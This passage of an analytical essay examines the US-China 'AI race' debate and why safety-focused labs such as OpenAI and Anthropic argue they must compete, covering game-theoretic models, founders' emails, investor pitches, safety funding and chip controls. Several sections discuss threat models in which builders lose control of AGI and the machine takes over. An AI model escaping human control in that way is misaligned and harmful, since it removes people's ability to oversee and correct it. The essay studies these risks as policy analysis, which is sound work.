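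Mearsheimer calls ideology "the velvet glove that covers the mailed fist," meaning that great powers pursue their interests and then describe them in kinder terms. American race talk doesn't fit this pattern well, because Washington has loosened its chip controls, so its words are harsher than its conduct. There must be some reason for the harsh words other than concealment. Perhaps they are aimed at Congress.

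To tell whether the talk drives the rivalry or the rivalry drives the talk, we would need cases where one changed without the other. Suppose American leaders stopped describing AI as a race for two years but kept their budgets, chip controls and military plans the same. If Chinese developers then took fewer risks, and nothing else had changed for them, the talk had been having an effect. If they carried on as before, the realists would have the better explanation. Conversely, if Chinese spies discovered a secret technical advance and China then sped up, the advance would have been enough to cause the change without any boasting.

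Timing alone could mislead, because a speech that comes before a surge in spending may announce a decision officials have already made. Private records would be better evidence, especially if they showed Chinese officials citing American speeches, rather than American chips and weapons, as their reason to hurry.

Even if one side were proven to be reacting to the other, words might have little to do with it. According to a summary from MIT, the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of conflict. In the spiral model, states want only to be secure, but when one raises its defence budget, its neighbours feel threatened and do the same. In the deterrence model, at least one state wants to expand, and restraint by the others encourages it. Dodge and Hochberg's German example fits the deterrence model. Critics of race talk usually have something like the spiral in mind, but budgets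 and weapons can drive a spiral without rhetoric.

### A contest without a finishing line

Critics of the word "race" object instead that it describes the contest wrongly. Arbel and Tokson observe that the space race had an obvious end, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI has no such moment, because each side keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps catching up. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think American officials should say so openly if that is what they mean by winning.

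The leader in AI also often shows the others where to go, according to Arbel and Tokson, whereas the race metaphor suggests that the faster runner pulls away. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

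Arbel and Tokson think the commercial prize is fragile for a similar reason. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which helps the leader stay ahead, but AI models have few such network effects. Customers can switch when a competitor is cheaper or more convenient.

In the Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl (2026) describes several contests where the White House sees one. Countries compete over the most capable models, over computing infrastructure, over whose technology and standards the world uses, and over putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around ten percent, but leading in one contest doesn't guarantee leading in the others. Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" division in which America leads in advanced AI services, while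 China spreads cheaper technology around the world and builds AI into machines.

A realist can accept nearly all of this. The nuclear arms race had no agreed finish line either, and the two sides still built tens of thousands of warheads. Temporary leads can also matter a great deal. Drexel doubts that either country will gain a lasting lead in AI, and he notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Yet he calls the Manhattan Project "indispensable" because an adversary getting the bomb first would have been catastrophic.

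Ferguson makes a similar point about Mythos, a model that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026. It found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within six to eighteen months. Ferguson writes that for at least six months, the United States would have such a model and China would not. That lead would be temporary, but six months is long enough to attack a rival's computers, and officials in Beijing have to consider that.

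Factories are harder to copy than knowledge, which gives the realists a reply to the argument about copying. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China the equipment for making advanced chips, and they cite estimates that such chokepoints could last five to ten years. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades because they depend on industrial capacity and on skills that are hard to write down. They also accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but they think officials should still weigh its value against the costs of getting it, as they would with medicines or power stations.

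The competition might have a finish line after all if AI systems became good enough to improve themselves, since an early leader could then pull further ahead with each round of improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would produce a permanent lead. They expect diminishing returns, and they expect hardware and electricity to become the bottlenecks. That might favor China, which has been adding generating capacity very quickly. Their forecast is weak evidence, though, because nobody has seen this process run its course.

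Despite their title, Arbel and Tokson mostly argue that the winner would gain little, but people can race for a prize that turns out to be worthless. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that it is a "fair response" to her own doubts to point out that the people involved are going fast and say they are racing. She argues that going fast may not be good for them, even if they care only about themselves. If she is right, beliefs about the prize are driving some of the speed, and what people say about the prize matters more than a realist would expect.

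### Whether racing serves the racer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, developed this argument most fully. Unlike Arbel and Tokson, they begin by accepting what people who favour racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters greatly who gets it, and that others are racing or will do so. They treat the strategic advantage as the finishing line, and remark that there is no such thing as a "GDP race".

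They then argue that hurrying would worsen three dangers that Rendall and colleagues also warn of: loss of control, a seizure of power and preventive war. Technical work on making AI obey would remove only the danger of losing control. Preventing a seizure of power or a preventive war requires laws and agreements that take time to negotiate.

Speed also weakens the technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, because a developer that would lose too much by stopping can do little with a warning.

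Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next question whether winning the race would give a country a decisive advantage. That might require being many steps ahead rather than one, and a rival could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. Very fast self-improvement by an AI system might produce a large enough lead, but it would also raise the risk that the leading country lost control of its system, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

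They express the argument as scores for one country, and warn readers to attach importance only to the order of the scores.

| Outcome for one country | Score according to advocates of racing | Score after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

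With the advocates' scores, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the revised scores, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than holding back. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A cautious official could therefore accept the revised scores and still decide to race.

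The case for restraint depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival much less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this claim by arguing that racing persuades the rival that it must race too, and that a country that isn't racing can still use deterrence or offer cooperation. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

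Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would actually limit the most advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They expect that China would sign one, cheat, and benefit while American courts made American companies comply, so they conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible. Mateusz, who analysed the case for racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that advocates of racing more often claim that China would race anyway than that racing is worthwhile even if it provokes China. Without the claim that China would race anyway, they would have to show that provoking a race would leave America better off, since America could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than before.

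Both sides therefore rely on a judgement about how much China's conduct depends on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. These were reasonable signs at the time that a race could still be avoided. But they don't show how China would respond to American restraint, and secrecy or a large state programme could quickly change these conditions.

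### Real competition, made worse by talk

Several writers think that the competition is real and that race talk aggravates it. Ferguson is the clearest example. He believes that China has rational grounds to fear an American lead, but he also blames American boasting. He cites news reports that credited AI with a large role in the American attack on Iran in 2026. He writes that these reports almost certainly exaggerated AI's role, but almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. He has the same worry about Hegseth's promise of an "AI-first" fighting force. He proposes arms control, which Dodge and Hochberg reject, and expects that slowing the superpowers' contest would also reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

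Drexel's criticism of race talk is milder, since he argues that it does harm but not that it causes racing. He accepts that AI will affect the balance of power but thinks the winner-takes-all story distracts officials from diplomacy and from the values that countries build into their technology.

*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a fear in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that technology is becoming a zero-sum game. It argues that this fear feeds industrial policy and huge investments, although nobody has a clear idea of what winning would look like. A University of Chicago thesis, *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), also treats the rivalry as real and argues that calling it an arms race shapes budgets and military planning.

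Arbel and Tokson are closer to this middle position than their title suggests. They expect "normal competitive pressures" to continue without the metaphor, but they think the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, the trap in Jervis's spiral model. In their account, however, each country is alarmed by the other's investment. The metaphor matters only if it raises that investment above what ordinary rivalry would have produced.

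Nobody in this group has measured how much race talk adds. Ferguson's best evidence of alarm in Beijing is an article in which Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called for more work on preventing risks from frontier technologies. A model that could break into most of the world's computers would have worried a security minister even if its makers had not mentioned China when they announced it, though Chen may have had American speeches in mind.

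## Why safety-minded companies say they must compete

A cautious official may fear AI and still decide to race, because holding back leaves the field to a rival. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic reasoned about companies in much the same way. They believed that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and they concluded that they should help to build it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever a careful developer decides to do.
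2. How it turns out depends partly on who builds it.
3. Only an organisation at the frontier, with models about as capable as anyone's, can study the worst risks and influence how the rest of the industry behaves.
4. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of money and speed.
5. So a careful developer should raise the money and compete.

The need for speed depends on a race. A careful developer has to hurry only because its rivals keep advancing the frontier. If they all slowed down, it could keep up without rushing. The other premises could be true without a race, unless "who builds it" means "who builds it first".

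But the list leaves out that the careful developer is also a competitor, and its arrival may make the others hurry. The conclusion follows only if the good the developer does at the frontier outweighs that harm.

### Someone other than Google

Altman made the core of this argument to Elon Musk in an email of 25 May 2015, about six months before they launched OpenAI. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin "a Manhattan Project for AI". Two years later, he reportedly told intelligence officials that China had such a project. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, lists the 2015 email among the documents from Musk's lawsuit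 against Altman.

He gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable or that Google would handle it badly. He did say his project would differ in that the technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, and the organisation would support regulation.

Musk gave his reason in February 2016, when he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Colleagues later wrote to him that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, "could create an AGI dictatorship". The fear that one company will hold too much power is different from the fear that a company will be careless, and a developer could justify one without justifying the other.

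OpenAI was supposed to be the better builder largely because it would share what it made. But Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

The emails also show how a belief about a rival can set the pace. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped to turn the public conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk was less detached. He thought it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and warned that without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". His rule is sensible for one company that dreads being beaten. If every company follows it, though, they will all go faster than the facts warrant. (Sutskever answered the same email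 by pointing out that nobody at OpenAI could build AI yet, because the key ideas were missing.)

On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. OpenAI's entry therefore intensified competition for researchers almost immediately, though higher pay doesn't mean anyone took more risks with the technology.

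Three years after Altman's email, OpenAI published a Charter that made the case for competing but also expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter's next principle was that OpenAI had to be on the cutting edge itself, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

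OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as a way of helping other organisations "instead of racing with them". The promise is a serious attempt to stop the argument from producing a race to the end. If every careful developer made the same promise and kept it, they would all help whichever was closest to success.

However, OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. The promise also does not cover a race against a careless rival, where the temptation to skip precautions would be greatest. And it allows unlimited competition until the last stage, when the competitors might already have backing from investors and governments. Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), does not repeat the promise, although he expects periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" before OpenAI goes further.

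### Research that needs the largest models

According to Fortune, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave the most detailed defence of the premise that safety research has to happen at the frontier.

Anthropic gives several reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, in which case researchers couldn't study them in weaker ones. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI and debate, work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model learns to correct its own answers against written principles. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous,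 somebody will have to produce convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expected to be possible only by using large models.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for them to build the models, and weaker still to sell them. Outside researchers could do some of the same work if developers gave them access, whether voluntarily or because a law required it. Anthropic itself planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. It could answer that outsiders get only as much access as a company allows, and that it also wanted an organisation experienced at putting new safety research into working products. OpenAI made a similar point, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

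Anthropic also called the choice "a difficult trade-off", because research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It said it generally did not publish work on making models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

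If Anthropic's account is right, the company gave up an early release because it did not want to speed up its competitors. That would also show that a developer can be at the frontier for a while without selling anything, although it would have difficulty paying for the next model without sales.

The argument is harder to defend in what Anthropic called pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can make AI safe once it is much smarter than people. Anthropic's task would then be to find evidence of this and warn people, and in a slightly less bleak case to support "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic said it should always act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had good evidence otherwise. But a company that has to stay at the frontier also helps advance it. In a pessimistic scenario, that is worthwhile only if the warning comes early enough and people believe a company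 that says its own product should not exist.

Anthropic later argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It called this "a calculated bet". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted the passage with scorn and objected that the real danger was the rich and powerful monopolising the technology. The objection resembles Musk's complaint about Google, but its target was a company whose founders had left OpenAI in search of something better.

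### What Anthropic reportedly told investors

The premise about money has the best evidence. Musk told OpenAI's founders that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", in an email that OpenAI released and Fortune (2024) reported. In 2015 he had wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, which was too little for anyone to keep up with Google for long.

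Donors were unlikely to provide billions, so the money had to come from people who expected a return. In April 2023, a month after "Core views" appeared, the news site TechCrunch reported on a presentation that Anthropic had prepared for investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises it. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to spend a billion dollars developing a model ten times more powerful than any then available. It said that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

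This is the clearest reported case of a safety-minded company using the idea of a race to raise capital. AIwire and Amadori and colleagues both quote the same sentence from TechCrunch, so the wording comes from a single source. AIwire asked Anthropic for comment and published no reply.

The quoted passages do not use the word "race", but the sentence describes an end point and gives a date for it. It uses the plural "companies", so Anthropic may have meant that a small group of leaders would stay close together while newcomers gave up. Many expensive industries work like that, and it is an ordinary thing to tell an investor. Amadori and colleagues read it more dramatically, citing it beside Aschenbrenner's writing as an example of the belief that self-improving AI would give the leader a permanent advantage.

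On either reading, the pitch gave investors a reason to invest immediately, because money that arrived after 2026 might come too late for the company to win. It would be hard to show that the sentence persuaded anyone, because Anthropic had already raised $704 million and Google reportedly owned about a tenth of the company.

In "Core views", published a month before the pitch, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deployed systems they couldn't trust. The pitch is consistent with that warning if the race is coming anyway and a careful company needs money to take part. A careful company also has a good reason to want a lead that nobody could close, because it might then be able to slow down. But in the reported passages Anthropic offers investors a commanding position in a market, and investors who have paid for that position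 may not agree to a slowdown.

It is too early to judge the forecast, which concerned what would happen after the models of 2025 and 2026. So far, leads have not lasted. OpenAI had an enormous lead after it released ChatGPT, but by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as playing catch-up with Anthropic. In the same article, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that a new round of funding would help the company meet demand and "stay at the research frontier".

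Critics see a simpler explanation, which is that the people making the argument profit from its conclusion. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over its commercialism, and Fortune calls their own company's commercial success "profoundly ironic". Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work on AI development might have biased its view of how fast AI would progress.

The usual reply is correct that a sincere person would also need the money, so seeking profit doesn't show whether founders are sincere. What they say about their motives is therefore weak evidence either way. Their conduct is better evidence when caution and profit conflict. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 counts in its favour. Altman's email also counts in his favour, though less, because he proposed a non-profit before there was a company to promote.

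The profit motive may matter more as a pressure on safety-minded companies than as a hidden reason for competing. A founder can sincerely believe the argument that the company must compete, raise billions because of it, and then find that investors, employees and customers all need the company to keep going. By then, the founder's sincerity no longer determines what the company does.

### From companies to countries

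Amodei applied the same reasoning to states in a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". He called his proposal an "entente strategy" and, according to Transformer, credited it to a draft from the think tank RAND. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly", and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. Amodei argued that as more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than fighting "a superior foe".

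In this version of the argument, democracies replace the careful developer and autocracies replace the careless one. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed to have won. Mateusz names Amodei's essay and Aschenbrenner's as the two texts that did most to spread the case for America racing to gain a decisive advantage.

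That case depends on four claims, which Mateusz separates: AI could give one superpower a decisive strategic advantage, it would be good for the United States to have that advantage, the United States could get it soon enough to make the attempt worthwhile, and the attempt would still be the best option after rivals reacted to it. Supporters mostly argue about the last claim and take the others for granted.

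Mateusz doubts that America could get such an advantage in time. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have violently turned away everyone who tried to make contact. A modern state could destroy them, but it couldn't make them adopt its values by means it would find morally acceptable. For Amodei's plan to work, AI would have to give democracies that kind of influence over a nuclear-armed China. Amodei could reply that he is offering a bargain, and that a country may accept a good bargain without being conquered. The democracies' lead would then have to be large enough to impress Beijing, but not necessarily decisive.

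Tegmark makes a more basic objection, which is that the strategy assumes democracies will control what they build. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever scales quickly will build it before anyone can control it. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

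Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised scores, racing was still better than letting a rival win alone. If Tegmark is right, a country gains nothing by racing, because the machine takes over no matter which country wins. In that case, racing only makes it more likely that somebody finishes, or makes it happen sooner, so a country should hold back whether or not its rival does.

Who finishes first matters only if there is a fair chance that the builders will keep control of AI. Amodei predicts that they will, though he agrees with Tegmark that they might not. A supporter of Amodei's entente could add that a country with a lead has time to work on safety that a country level with its rivals does not. That is a good argument if the leader uses the time that way, but Amodei also wants democracies to scale quickly, and the faster they scale, the less time they have.

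A reader's comment beneath Tegmark's essay suggests that the two men differ mainly over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule is the worse or more likely disaster. Someone who expects China to impose such rule if it wins might accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI. This seems a fair explanation of why people who agree that AI could be catastrophic give opposite advice.

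Tegmark's claim that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one is weaker, because he gives no evidence for it. His own proposal also needs China's co-operation. He wants each country to go "full steam ahead" with AI tools that people can control, and to forbid AGI until its makers can show it is safe, as regulators already do with medicines. Developers would have to quantify the risk, as the makers of nuclear reactors do. He thinks China would adopt such rules out of self-interest, because it doesn't want to lose control any more than America does. This is plausible only if officials in Beijing share his view of the danger.

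The entente could also try and lose. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win such a race, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Amadori and colleagues find that supporters of the strategy generally accept this. These supporters treat China as a serious contender and present the strategy as the best way to improve the odds.

### Would somebody build it anyway?

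The argument for competing begins with the claim that advanced AI is inevitable. Altman thought in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and in 2026 Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". The claim could mean at least two things. One is that somebody will build advanced AI eventually. Another is that somebody will build it about as soon, and in about the same way, whether or not a particular developer takes part.

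The weaker meaning is easier to believe, but the argument requires something close to the stronger one. If AGI would have come in 2060 without the careful developers and comes in 2030 with them, they have deprived the world of thirty years of research on how to control it.

The history of these companies makes it hard to fully accept the stronger meaning. By Anthropic's account, members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019, which showed that developers could improve AI predictably by making models larger and training them on more data. The same people then led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that demonstrated the approach. Their work sped up AI development. Others might have found the same laws a year or two later, since Google had the researchers and the computers. Nobody knows how much later, and a year or two could matter a good deal if AGI is close.

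AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats inevitability as a story that makes AI's present course hard to contest. Tegmark's comparison with medicines supports this view, since companies would profit from selling untested drugs but governments mostly stop them. Even "Core views" considers supporting a halt if the evidence turns out badly, so it does not treat progress as unstoppable. Anthropic could say that a halt becomes possible only after someone has produced that evidence, which is its reason for being at the frontier. But that would still mean AI development can be stopped once enough people are frightened of it.

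The claim that staying out would not stop AI can be true for each developer but false for all of them together. Google would have carried on without OpenAI, and OpenAI would have carried on without Anthropic. Yet if all of them had stayed out, far fewer people would have been building AI. Each company goes ahead because it believes the others will, which makes the belief self-fulfilling.

The argument that safety-minded companies must compete has also produced more competitors. Musk hoped that OpenAI would be a counterweight to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and later started xAI, which offers a rival to ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). Each new company had to keep up with the previous careful developer as well as its other rivals. Tegmark later described a camp within AI safety whose members believe that superintelligence is inevitable,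 so it is better for their own group to build it.

An argument isn't wrong because several companies can use it. They can't all be the most careful developer, but one of them might be, and three careful companies may be better than none. The Charter's promise to assist a safety-conscious project was meant for this situation, but it works only between developers who trust each other. Anthropic exists because its founders lost confidence in OpenAI, and people who leave a company over its priorities are unlikely to decide soon afterwards that they should assist it.

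A broader criticism is that the race comes from an ideology. "The Compendium", a long 2024 online essay by Connor Leahy and others, including two who also co-wrote the Amadori paper, blames the race largely on people who expect AGI to bring a utopia if the right group builds it. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of profiteering, because it implies that the founders mean what they say. The early emails fit the ideology explanation somewhat better, since Altman and Musk were worrying about who would control AI before either had any AI to sell. Calling a belief an ideology doesn't show that it is false, and the founders could call their critics' beliefs an ideology too. But if the criticism is right, limiting the profits from AI would not by itself end the race.

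### Who would otherwise hold the place

If the first two premises are true, whether a careful developer should enter depends on whom it would replace.

Let *o* be the chance of disaster if some other developer is in the lead when AI becomes dangerous, and *c* the chance if the careful developer is. Let *p* be the chance that the careful developer, having entered, ends up in the lead. Entry lowers the risk by *p* × (*o* − *c*). It also makes everyone hurry, which raises the risk by some amount, *d*. Leaving aside any research that the newcomer shares, entry makes the world safer only if

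*p* × (*o* − *c*) > *d*.

The table uses invented numbers. The careful developer has a 25 percent chance of leading and, if it leads, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

| Developer who would otherwise lead | Chance of disaster if it leads | Reduction in risk from entry, before counting the extra hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 40 percent | 7.5 percentage points |
| Ordinary | 20 percent | 2.5 points |
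| Nearly as careful as the newcomer | 12 percent | 0.5 points |
| More careful than the newcomer believes | 8 percent | −0.5 points |

If the newcomer adds three points of risk by speeding everyone up, entry is worthwhile against the reckless developer but slightly harmful against an ordinary one.

The argument therefore depends on a large difference between the newcomer and the developer it displaces, which founders are badly placed to judge. They know their own good intentions and tend to hear about a rival's faults. In 2015 the developer to be displaced was Google, whose AI laboratory was run by Hassabis. Tegmark lists him with Altman and Amodei among the company heads who have warned that AI could escape human control. Musk's distrust of him was about power, and the emails contain little evidence that OpenAI would be more careful. Anthropic's founders could judge OpenAI from the inside,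 which gives their opinion more weight, but OpenAI had also been set up to be careful.

The difference also has to last. A company that is careful when it has forty employees and no product may become like any other once it has to raise billions every year. The argument depends on how the company would behave in the lead, with a rival a few months behind, and the premise about money suggests that it would be under heavy pressure by then. If *c* rises towards *o*, the benefit shrinks towards zero while the extra hurry remains.

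Finally, the argument assumes that a careful company at the frontier keeps a careless one out. The phrase "cede that ground" implies this by treating the number of positions as fixed. A newcomer does take some investors and chips from its competitors, since both are limited. But Google was still at the frontier after OpenAI arrived, and both were still there after Anthropic arrived, so the newcomers mostly added positions. A developer that adds a position can still lower the risk by being first at the crucial moment, or by sharing research that makes every model safer. It can also try for what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which its safety practices push the others to match them. If it does none of these, it only adds to the competition.

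## Race arguments in safety funding, chip controls and national AI projects

Safety advocates and their funders have tried to influence U.S. government decisions about banning chip exports and funding a Manhattan Project for AI. Critics accuse them of spreading race language in Washington in the process.

The most detailed account of who promoted the race story is "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry used the race to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer is largely based on the paper. Her evidence includes public statements, lobbying documents, contracts, donations, officials' careers and interviews with China specialists. She compares what people asked for with what the government then did. This can show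 who wanted a policy, who had access to officials and who stood to profit, but not what the government would have done without them.

Liu finds that those with influence under Biden included Eric Schmidt, CSET and RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. She links this group to the belief that AGI might come soon and to the policy of keeping advanced chips out of China. Those with influence under Trump were investors and companies connected to Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and the investor Peter Thiel. Sriram Krishnan, who joined the White House after working at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Both groups talked about beating China, but the Trump-era group was readier to sell it chips. Safety funders gave mainly to the Biden-era group.

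### Grants, jobs and influence

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2019 it granted $55 million to start CSET. It also funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In a report on global computing power, CNAS, another Washington think tank, thanks Open Philanthropy for making the report possible. The funding statement in RAND's *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (2025) lists ten donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. RAND states there that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

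Open Philanthropy also had ties to companies with an interest in AI policy. It gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic had reportedly grown to about $500 million. He transferred it to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

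Some of the critics have the same funder. Coefficient Giving supports both Transformer, which Hashim edits, and the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist.

The effect of the grants is much harder to establish. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claimed that the chip controls of October 2022 "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. Jacobin's evidence was that senior White House officials with links to CSET had earlier written in favour of using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. Davis, in *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, also thought that a network from this movement was the main force behind the controls.

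Liu is more careful, citing a Wired report that traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They included Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and now runs RAND, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both advised the White House on technology.

Members of this network wanted chip controls before they had the power to introduce them. Matheny told a House committee in 2020 that the United States and its allies should jointly restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. Saif Khan made similar arguments in several CSET papers, then joined the National Security Council in 2021.

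But many others wanted chip controls too. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the controls, and Republicans asked for more. The first Trump administration had restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, the year CSET opened. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats his remark as central to the policy. An administration with that aim would probably have restricted chips in some form, whoever it had hired.

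CSET's former staff may have had more effect on the form of the controls. The early restrictions targeted particular firms, while the 2022 rules targeted the computing power behind advanced AI, a change that *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls a decisive shift. CSET's researchers had studied this kind of control. A few officials who knew which chips and machines mattered could plausibly have had a large effect on the details of a policy that the people around them already favoured in outline.

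Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He had entered government under a law that lets universities lend experts to federal agencies, and he pointed out that Trump had used it too. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, told Politico in 2023 that its fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest in letting fellows work on laws that could affect their funders.

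Buchanan's and Zwetsloot's replies are about whether anyone broke a rule or promoted a funder's policy. They don't answer the milder complaint that a donor who never mentions chips to a researcher can still choose to fund researchers who favour chip controls, and that a government hiring from a small circle will tend to hear the same few opinions.

Funding people who support chip controls is also different from funding race talk, and some of the money went to institutions whose staff criticised such talk. This makes it hard to believe that the funder was simply paying for race talk. Zwetsloot helped compile the 2018 count of search results for "AI arms race", which appeared in an essay warning against zero-sum thinking about China. CSET published the studies of how often the media described AI as a competition. Paul Scharre, who thinks "arms race" is the wrong term for military AI, works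 at CNAS.

### Why safety advocates want chip controls

The safety case for chip controls starts from the idea that a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. A developer six months ahead can spend nearly six months on extra testing and still be first, and the controls lengthen the lead by slowing the rival.

Chip controls might also make AI easier to govern by limiting the number of developers. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which inspectors can count. If fewer developers have enough chips, fewer have to agree to a safety rule, and violations are harder to hide.

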